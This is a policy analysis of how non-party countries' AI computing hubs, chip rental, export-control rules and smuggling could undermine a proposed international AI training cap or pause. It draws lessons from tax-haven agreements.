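# Third-country AI computing hubs as a way around an international training cap or pause

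## Training caps, pauses and the countries outside them

A training cap forbids AI training runs above a set amount of computation. A pause temporarily halts a whole class of AI training or research. Some researchers want governments to adopt such limits by international agreement, probably starting with the United States and China, where most advanced AI development takes place. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. If the two governments made one, it would bind the states that joined (the parties) but would not directly bind the others (the non-parties). Training that the agreement had stopped elsewhere could then move to a third-country hub, meaning here a large concentration of AI chips in a non-party state.

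*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one version of an international training cap or pause in detail. The authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They want a halt that might last decades. Their draft is stricter than most governments would now consider, but it gives specific numbers.

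### What a cap would count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. Drafters have reason to define a training run broadly, because under a narrower definition a developer could do much of the work under another name. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including the first pass over a huge body of data (pre-training) as well as later fine-tuning and learning by trial and error.

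The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 (4 trillion trillion) FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

Runs of that size need specialized chips. Analysts commonly measure these in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips connected to work on one task form a cluster. The time a cluster needs to reach a FLOP limit is the limit divided by the cluster's speed. Chips rarely run at their full rated speed, so the times below assume half of it, as Scher and colleagues do when pricing training runs.

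| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

These figures are calculated, and they generously assume that a large cluster is as efficient as a small one. Even so, a site with a thousand H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so a country would not need one of the world's largest campuses to matter.

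Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, mainly so that developers can restart from the latest one after a hardware failure. A developer who also has the code and data can use a checkpoint to resume training on different chips in another country. An order to stop a run therefore leaves the work already done intact unless somebody secures or deletes the checkpoints.

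Computing power, algorithms and data all improve AI, so a rule could target any of them. Computing power is the easiest to inspect. Algorithms and data are information, which people can easily copy, while AI chips are expensive physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Frontier development takes thousands of these chips, as Scher and colleagues point out, and inspectors can count them and check how they are being used.

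A fixed FLOP limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that once took nine times as much computation. The smallest cluster worth worrying about, and therefore the smallest hub, would shrink at the same pace. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs. They call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it.

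### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some models that anyone can already download, including both mentioned above, were trained with more compute than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they expect negotiators to revisit it. Other designs set higher limits. If the cap were raised a hundredfold, to 10^26 FLOP, a violator would need a hundred times as many chips or a hundred times as long, and far fewer sites abroad could host a prohibited run.

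The second main rule is that any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to monitoring. The threshold is this low because, as the table shows, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the prohibited level, which gives others time to notice. To stop owners from splitting a cluster on paper, the If Anyone Builds It draft adds that chips count together if they share a site, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work jointly on one task. Parties would have 120 days to find their clusters and bring them into declared sites.

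That draft also describes how supervision of a mid-sized run might work. The state reports the run before it starts and hands over the training code. A new international agency then has 30 days to object, though it can extend the period. It may ask for checkpoints during the run and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. In practice, the draft combines a permanent cap on large runs with a power to pause smaller ones. A developer thinking of leaving may wait if it expects a six-month pause, but a cap with no end date gives it a much stronger reason to pay for the move.

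Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members and room for others later. The website draft instead has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it could change the rules quickly. But a country with a large computing campus would be joining a system run by two other governments, and it might want a seat, or something else of value, before it opened the campus to inspectors. For states that stayed out, Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions, with disruption of dangerous projects as a later resort.

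### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have not agreed to a cap or pause on AI training. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side, and they match closely apart from the name of the technology. The White House promised another exchange by November, and Beijing promised one in November. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel.

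Some companies had gone a little further than the governments. That same month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also scaling back its development. Each company decided on its own, and Amodei warned at the time that Chinese firms might pull ahead. Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought the two countries were unlikely to cooperate substantially soon, because both see AI as an area of economic and military competition.

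Expectations for November were modest. On November 10 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the same speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

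Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favored at least "minimum guardrails" for the technology but had not discussed what the phrase meant, and that he opposed strong regulation, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account there includes no limit on training. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue that month. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

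### Three routes out of an agreement

Leakage is restricted activity that moves outside the area where a rule applies because of the rule. For example, a training cap causes leakage if it leads an American or Chinese developer to move a training run to a country outside the agreement. If that country trains a large model that it would have trained anyway, the agreement has a gap in its coverage, but the model does not count as leakage.

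The simplest way around a cap is for a developer to move its checkpoint, code and data, and perhaps some of its staff, to a hub in a non-party country and continue training there. Whether this would break the agreement depends on how the parties define their jurisdiction. The If Anyone Builds It draft would oblige each party to stop runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which clearly covers a data center in Texas but less clearly covers a foreign subsidiary or a company that has re-registered abroad. The same draft treats further training of any model that predates the treaty as post-training, for which the limit is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general cap. A developer would therefore gain nothing by moving an old model to a laxer neighboring country that had also joined, but neither limit would apply in a non-party.

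Remote access is less disruptive because the developer and its engineers stay at home and rent chips abroad, usually from a cloud provider. Only the computation takes place in the hub. Governments already take this route seriously. AsiaOne reports that on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centers. The measure shows that customers can use hardware they could not easily import. It is weaker evidence about a cap, because the Chinese firms are short of chips and their own government has not forbidden them to train. A firm evading a cap would have to hide from its home regulator, and its staff or payment records could expose it.

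The third possibility is that a party to the agreement cheats. Its government observes the limits at home, where inspectors visit, and secretly sponsors a project in a non-party, where they have no right of entry. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and covert state projects by members as two ways their plan could fail, and secret sponsorship abroad combines them. It is also the hardest case to police, because the home government, which in the other cases is presumed to want to stop its companies, is supplying the money and perhaps chips and diplomatic cover.

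### How long a two-country deal might last

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how quickly others would catch up if only some countries paused. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They cite data from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, but give no calculation. They add that the time from today's frontier to superintelligence is unclear, so catching up with the frontier would not necessarily mean reaching the outcome they fear.

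The estimate is best read as a judgment of how far independent developers in other countries trailed the leaders in late 2025. Leakage could shorten that lag considerably. A leading company that resumed its training run abroad would start from its latest checkpoint with no knowledge gap to close, and a local developer could gain much of that advantage by hiring the company's engineers. However, moving a leading developer's work to a foreign campus would be an obvious provocation to two powerful governments, while a local laboratory's slow progress might not be.

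The authors propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and expect it to attract nearly every other state through shared concern, security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses, with sanctions for those that hold back. The nuclear precedent only partly supports this forecast. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet, as the notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft acknowledge, India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A handful of holdouts could matter even more under a training cap if they were the countries with the chips.

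## Computing capacity outside the United States and China

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China, the two countries that a training cap would probably bind first. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary from a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together have about 18%. The estimate rests mainly on customs records.

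Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running, if chips take three months to get from sale to operation. If the 18% share outside the United States and China applied then, roughly 2.9 million H100-equivalents were operating in those other countries. By the same analysis, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

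The true figure could be lower. Customs records may list a smuggled chip under the country it passed through, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China make up roughly 3% of the world's stock. Large training runs also need chips in clusters, which may be more concentrated in the United States and China than chips in general. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance in Epoch AI's database of clusters, China had 15%, and other countries had about 10%. If the same share applied to the 16 million running chips, 1.6 million would be outside the United States and China.

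Some published rankings show far more capacity outside the United States and China because they count unbuilt campuses. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, more than manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### Announced projects

Developers usually describe planned sites by their electrical capacity. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists the projects of a gigawatt or more that companies and governments have announced for sites outside the United States, China and Europe.

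| Country | Announced projects (gigawatts) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 5 |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 | 2.5 |

The total is almost 24 gigawatts. An Nvidia Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. On those assumptions, a gigawatt supports around 1.25 million H100-equivalents, and the total would support about 30 million, 50% more than the world had bought by the end of 2025.

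Much of this capacity may arrive late or never. According to Europe 2031, multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may face a higher risk of failure than those in the United States or Europe. Many have no firm date, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff included smaller projects with no stated year in their 2030 total for planned clusters. The world's largest markets are growing too, so Europe 2031 assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold only about 11% of computing capacity by the end of the decade. It projects 21 gigawatts for Europe by 2031, and European states would also be non-parties to a cap or pause until they joined.

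Cheap electricity only partly explains where AI computing capacity is located. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modeled trade in AI computing among 85 countries for the World Bank. Chips make up most of the cost of producing computation and sell at a world price, so that cost differs by only 12 to 20% between countries. Small problems with regulation, financing or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap power. The cost difference would hardly matter to a developer avoiding a cap, because the alternative would be not training at all. Trust might matter more than usual, since the developer would be placing its most valuable model in the jurisdiction of a government that had chosen to stay outside the agreement.

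### How long a prohibited run would take

The run times given earlier for clusters of different sizes come from a simple formula:

run time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in use. At 40% utilization, a more cautious assumption than the 50% used earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 25,000 seconds, or 7 hours, and 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Sixteen H100s would need about 5 years to reach the limit.

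By the same formula, a developer would need about 97,000 H100-equivalents to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within 30 days. The 2.9 million H100-equivalents estimated above could in principle carry out about 30 such runs at once. In practice, most of those chips are busy serving customers, and many are in clusters that are too small. But a developer leaving the United States or China would need only one suitable cluster, and 97,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the existing capacity outside those countries.

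### Who controls the chips

Many of the chips outside the United States belong to American companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies run data centers in many countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many large systems through the cloud, so the users may be in a third country.

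More than one government can have power over a single site. An Amazon data center in the UAE has to follow Emirati law, but the US government can also give orders to Amazon. If the United States joined a cap and applied it to the foreign operations of its companies, an American-owned site abroad would be a poor way to avoid the cap. A cluster owned by a local company would be harder for the United States to control, but US export law still applies to the chips after the first sale and can require a license to resell them, transfer them within the country or change their use.

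Almost every large hub depends on chips subject to those rules. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. A host government that had a dispute with the United States could keep running the chips it had but would struggle to buy more.

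### Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

The UAE has the largest single project on the list. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the U.S. and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium, and its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42.

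Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. Half a million Blackwell chips would fill about a gigawatt of capacity. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, thought the Emirati deal and a similar Saudi one raised real concerns for the United States, including the diversion of chips, but that it could address them all.

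Approvals have come more slowly than those terms suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Even if G42 received all 35,000, it would have only about a third of its proposed yearly share. A cluster of that size would still equal almost 90,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

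An authorization only sets a ceiling on purchases, and public reporting gives little idea of how many chips have arrived, so construction is a better guide. The campus's first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, was due to have its first 200 megawatts running by the end of 2026, and in September The Straits Times still described that capacity as on its way. With Blackwell chips, 200 megawatts would power about 250,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. That would be a serious training site, although it is only 4% of the campus's announced 5 gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

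Saudi Arabia's plans are further from completion. Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, intends to build more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* [Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war], 2026). At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost about $180 billion. Humain says its construction is on schedule.

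The largest projects in both countries depend on American chips and partners, and the UAE also hosts American troops, so the United States could put strong pressure on them to comply with a cap. If its support for the cap was halfhearted, or if it had secretly sponsored the training itself, the same ties would make the Gulf a convenient location.

### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers

War has made the region less attractive. After the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

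Iran's armed forces then released a video in April warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the complex is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran had also attacked.

Emirati officials are now revising the plan for the campus, which originally put everything on one site of 10 square miles. Four people told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country, with the first phase staying where it is. Officials are also considering air defenses and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how much cost or time the changes would add.

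Construction has continued in both countries despite the attacks. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail AI data center construction worldwide, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment. A developer that moved a halted training run to the Gulf would face the more immediate risk of a strike on the data center. Regular checkpoints would limit the lost computation to hours or days if copies survived elsewhere, but replacing the chips could take far longer, especially if each shipment needed an American license.

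### Malaysia and its neighbors

Southeast Asia has less announced capacity than the Gulf, but more of its activity already resembles the leakage that a cap might cause. Malaysia is the main center. American and Chinese technology companies are both investing billions of dollars in very large data centers there, and the construction is putting pressure on local resources (Satariano and Wu, 2026, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, a *New York Times* article in Portuguese translation). Europe 2031 lists Malaysia, Australia and Japan among the countries planning several sites of a few hundred megawatts each.

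This mixture makes it harder to say who controls the Malaysian hub than who controls the Abu Dhabi campus. Malaysia's government has authority over all the sites, while the American and Chinese governments influence the companies based in their own countries. Some important operators are based in neither country. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of those processors at Megaspeed's sites. American officials are examining the company's links to China.

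Either number is large enough to matter, because a single intermediary only a few years old has acquired many times the hardware needed for a prohibited run. If the 86,000 processors were only as fast as H100s and worked as one cluster, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 8 hours. They are probably spread over several sites and busy with customers' work, so the real time would be longer.

### Renting chips abroad

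Chinese companies already train their models on advanced American chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). They train abroad because export controls prevent them from freely importing the same chips into China, which makes this the closest existing parallel to companies moving training abroad to avoid a cap.

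Renting out computing power remotely was generally lawful for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that American export controls therefore did not stop data centers from renting capacity to customers in countries that could not receive the chips themselves. Exceptions included customers on sanctions lists and certain forbidden uses.

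A Chinese developer could lawfully rent a cluster abroad, but it could not buy the chips for one through a foreign subsidiary without an American license. Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed this license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, even at a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS restated the rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that there were questions at the time about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire such chips.

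The amount of rented capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count toward China's total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves out rented chips. China's share of the world's computing capacity by location, about 10%, therefore understates what its developers can use.

### The American rule of November 2026

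An American rule in force since November 19, 2026 covers remote access for the first time. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. The rule regulates the chips and does not make every rental a controlled export.

Anyone exporting, reselling or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing capacity to Chinese companies. The restriction also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, and it applies to subsidiaries wherever they are. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second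 by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

Data centers that share resources and balance their work as one unit count together toward the threshold. A data center can also need a license if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if its owner did not plan to when it bought the chips. Sites that were already providing this much capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

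The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to break other states' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The government is discussing the details with American officials.

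The rule should make large offshore projects harder for Chinese developers, but it is too recent to have shown much effect. It would also be a poor substitute for a training cap. A Chinese developer could rent a cluster just below the licensing threshold and still exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, since 760 H100s at 40% utilization reach that total in about 38 days. The same cluster would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold would be better suited to enforcing a higher cap. A developer might also rent from several unconnected companies and stay under the threshold at each.

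American developers face few of these restrictions. The licensing requirement for the five countries exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States, although exporters must report the transactions. An American company that wanted to avoid a cap at home could therefore send chips to its own data center in Malaysia. The new rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The abolished provisions include an export category for the parameters of AI models. Because a checkpoint consists largely of parameters, this control would have applied directly to moving some partly trained models abroad.

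### Smuggled chips

Smuggling, unlike offshore rental, sends the chips themselves to China, in violation of American law. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing capacity. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For instance, Epoch AI thought investigators might have detected anywhere from 10 to 80% of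 diverted chips.

Most known smuggling schemes send chips through intermediaries in other countries. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed it on to China. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China and suggests that most of the rest did too. Epoch AI also counts the roughly 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites as possible smuggling, but with much less confidence.

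Trade records suggest that Malaysia is an important route for smuggling chips to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

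Malaysia's government has begun to act against some shipments. In October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 AI servers worth $12.1 million that lacked a permit for onward transport. Officials said only that the cargo was going to another Asian country (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*). The seizure shows that a host state can enforce its own rules, but the servers were worth less than half a percent of the gap in the trade figures.

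Smuggled chips would make a cap harder to verify from its first day. Press investigations found dealers in China handling orders of 200 or 300 chips, and 300 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three months. The draft agreement would require China to find clusters of that size and move them into declared sites, but their owners may have kept them out of official records.

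## What tax havens show about partial agreements

A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts activity because it does not apply or enforce other states' rules. A country that stays out of an AI training cap could become one by hosting a computing hub, but nobody can measure this yet because no cap exists. Tax havens are the best-documented comparison. Governments have acted together against them twice since 2009, leaving gaps both times, and economists have used banking data to trace where the money went.

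### How a haven earns its income

A tax haven makes money because other countries charge taxes. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) gives the example of a French household. A French bank automatically reports the household's investment income to the tax authority, so the household cannot evade tax on it. At the time of the study, a Swiss bank did not, so the French authorities had to rely on the household to declare the income. Clients would pay for this secrecy as long as it cost them less than the tax. Zucman had earlier estimated that havens held around 8% of the world's household financial wealth.

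The number of tax havens can grow. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, studied 48 havens and found that rising demand for offshore services led countries to become havens. Becoming a haven raised their GDP per person, and competition from other havens then led them to update their regulations.

A similar trade could develop around a training cap. A developer would pay a hub up to the value of a training run the cap forbids, and the host government could take part of the payment in taxes or fees. The hub might not need to offer secrecy, since the run would be legal in the host country.

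### The G20 treaties of 2009

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to share bank information. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, listed 42 havens as non-compliant and said each needed to sign at least 12 information-sharing treaties. Within five days all of them had promised to do so, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

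Havens could easily meet the target without conceding much. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax. A complete network would have required about 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman counted only about 1,000 cases by mid-2011 in which a new treaty or a change in the law had allowed a haven to share information with another country.

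The treaties were also weak because a tax authority could obtain information only by naming a taxpayer and giving good grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

To measure the effect, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The data showed how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. Their basic equation was:

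log(deposits) = constant + β × treaty + country-pair effect + quarter effect + error

The treaty variable is 1 if the depositors' country and the haven have an information-sharing treaty in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The country-pair effect controls for anything permanent about the two places, such as distance or a shared language, and the quarter effect controls for worldwide events such as the financial crisis. β therefore measures how deposits changed after a treaty, compared with deposits between countries that had none. The estimate was −0.116, a fall of about 11%. Companies with no reason to fear the treaties owned roughly half the deposits, so deposits by tax evaders probably fell by closer to 22%.

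Most of the money that moved seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When a country such as France signed one more treaty, French deposits rose by an average of 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France, and by 1.8% in those that had also stayed out of a European scheme for taxing interest. They did not rise in havens that had a treaty with France. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

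Johannesen and Zucman tested whether something else could explain the pattern. Deposits that banks held with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties. Countries also had not tended to sign treaties with havens where their residents' deposits were already shrinking. However, the evidence that deposits moved to other havens is less robust than the evidence that they initially fell. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for separate yearly shocks in every haven and every depositor country, they still found that treaties reduced deposits but could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

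One case shows how a tax evader might respond when only some havens agree to share information. After France and Switzerland made such an agreement in August 2009, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

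### Automatic exchange and the United States

The second attempt fixed many of these faults. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks identify accounts that foreigners own and report them to their own governments every year. If a company that exists only to hold assets owns the account, the bank must also report the person who controls the company. The governments then send the information to the owners' home countries without waiting for a request. More than 100 countries and territories joined, including most of the well-known havens.

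*Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi-Eberhard, Spengel and Stage, 2020) reports that the new standard reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%. This is close to the 11% that Johannesen and Zucman found for the earlier treaties, but their figure compares places with and without a treaty, during a period when total deposits in havens barely changed. The 2020 paper compares havens with ordinary financial centers, so moving money from one haven to another would not by itself produce a fall.

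Some of the money that left tax havens may have gone to the United States, which did not join the Common Reporting Standard. The working paper *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) covers deposits belonging to residents of EU and OECD countries from late 2014 to late 2017. Once the first countries began collecting information, deposits in the United States were on average 10.9% higher than deposits in other countries that were not havens, an increase worth about $60 billion. Havens lost about $46 billion when they passed their reporting laws, but the two amounts come from separate comparisons and are not necessarily the same money.

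The result for the United States is less certain than the one for havens because it depends on a single country, so anything else that attracted foreign money to American banks at that time could have contributed. Casi and colleagues found no matching change in American economic growth and ended their sample before the 2018 tax reform, but they still caution against attributing the whole increase to the new standard.

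The United States had helped inspire the system but declined to join it. A 2010 law already made foreign banks report the accounts of American citizens, so the US government received most of the information it wanted and sent much less in return. The country also had a large, stable financial system and, at the time, no general requirement for companies to disclose their real owners.

The United States would presumably be a founding party to a training cap, so the haven would have to be another country. The American experience as a tax haven suggests that a large, wealthy country with reliable courts might be more attractive than the obvious candidates, small states that advertise their independence from foreign rules. Customers could trust such a country with valuable property, and other governments would find it hard to coerce. Several European countries and Japan fit that description and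 could become hubs if they stayed out of the agreement.

### What happened after countries signed

The first response to an agreement can be misleading. Menkhoff and Miethe (2019), in *Tax evasion in new disguise?*, followed 1,397 pairs of countries from 2003 to 2017. They found that treaties to exchange information on request cut deposits in havens by 27.5%, more than twice Johannesen and Zucman's estimate. But the effect wore off, and treaties signed after 2010 had no effect. Deposits fell similarly when automatic exchange began.

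Menkhoff and Miethe do not think movement between havens fully explains these results, and they found no evidence that owners had begun declaring the money. They infer that evaders found new ways to disguise it. The fading effect may also help explain why researchers disagree about the older treaties. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), an International Monetary Fund study covering 1995 to 2018, found no significant effect from exchange on request but a 25% fall from automatic exchange.

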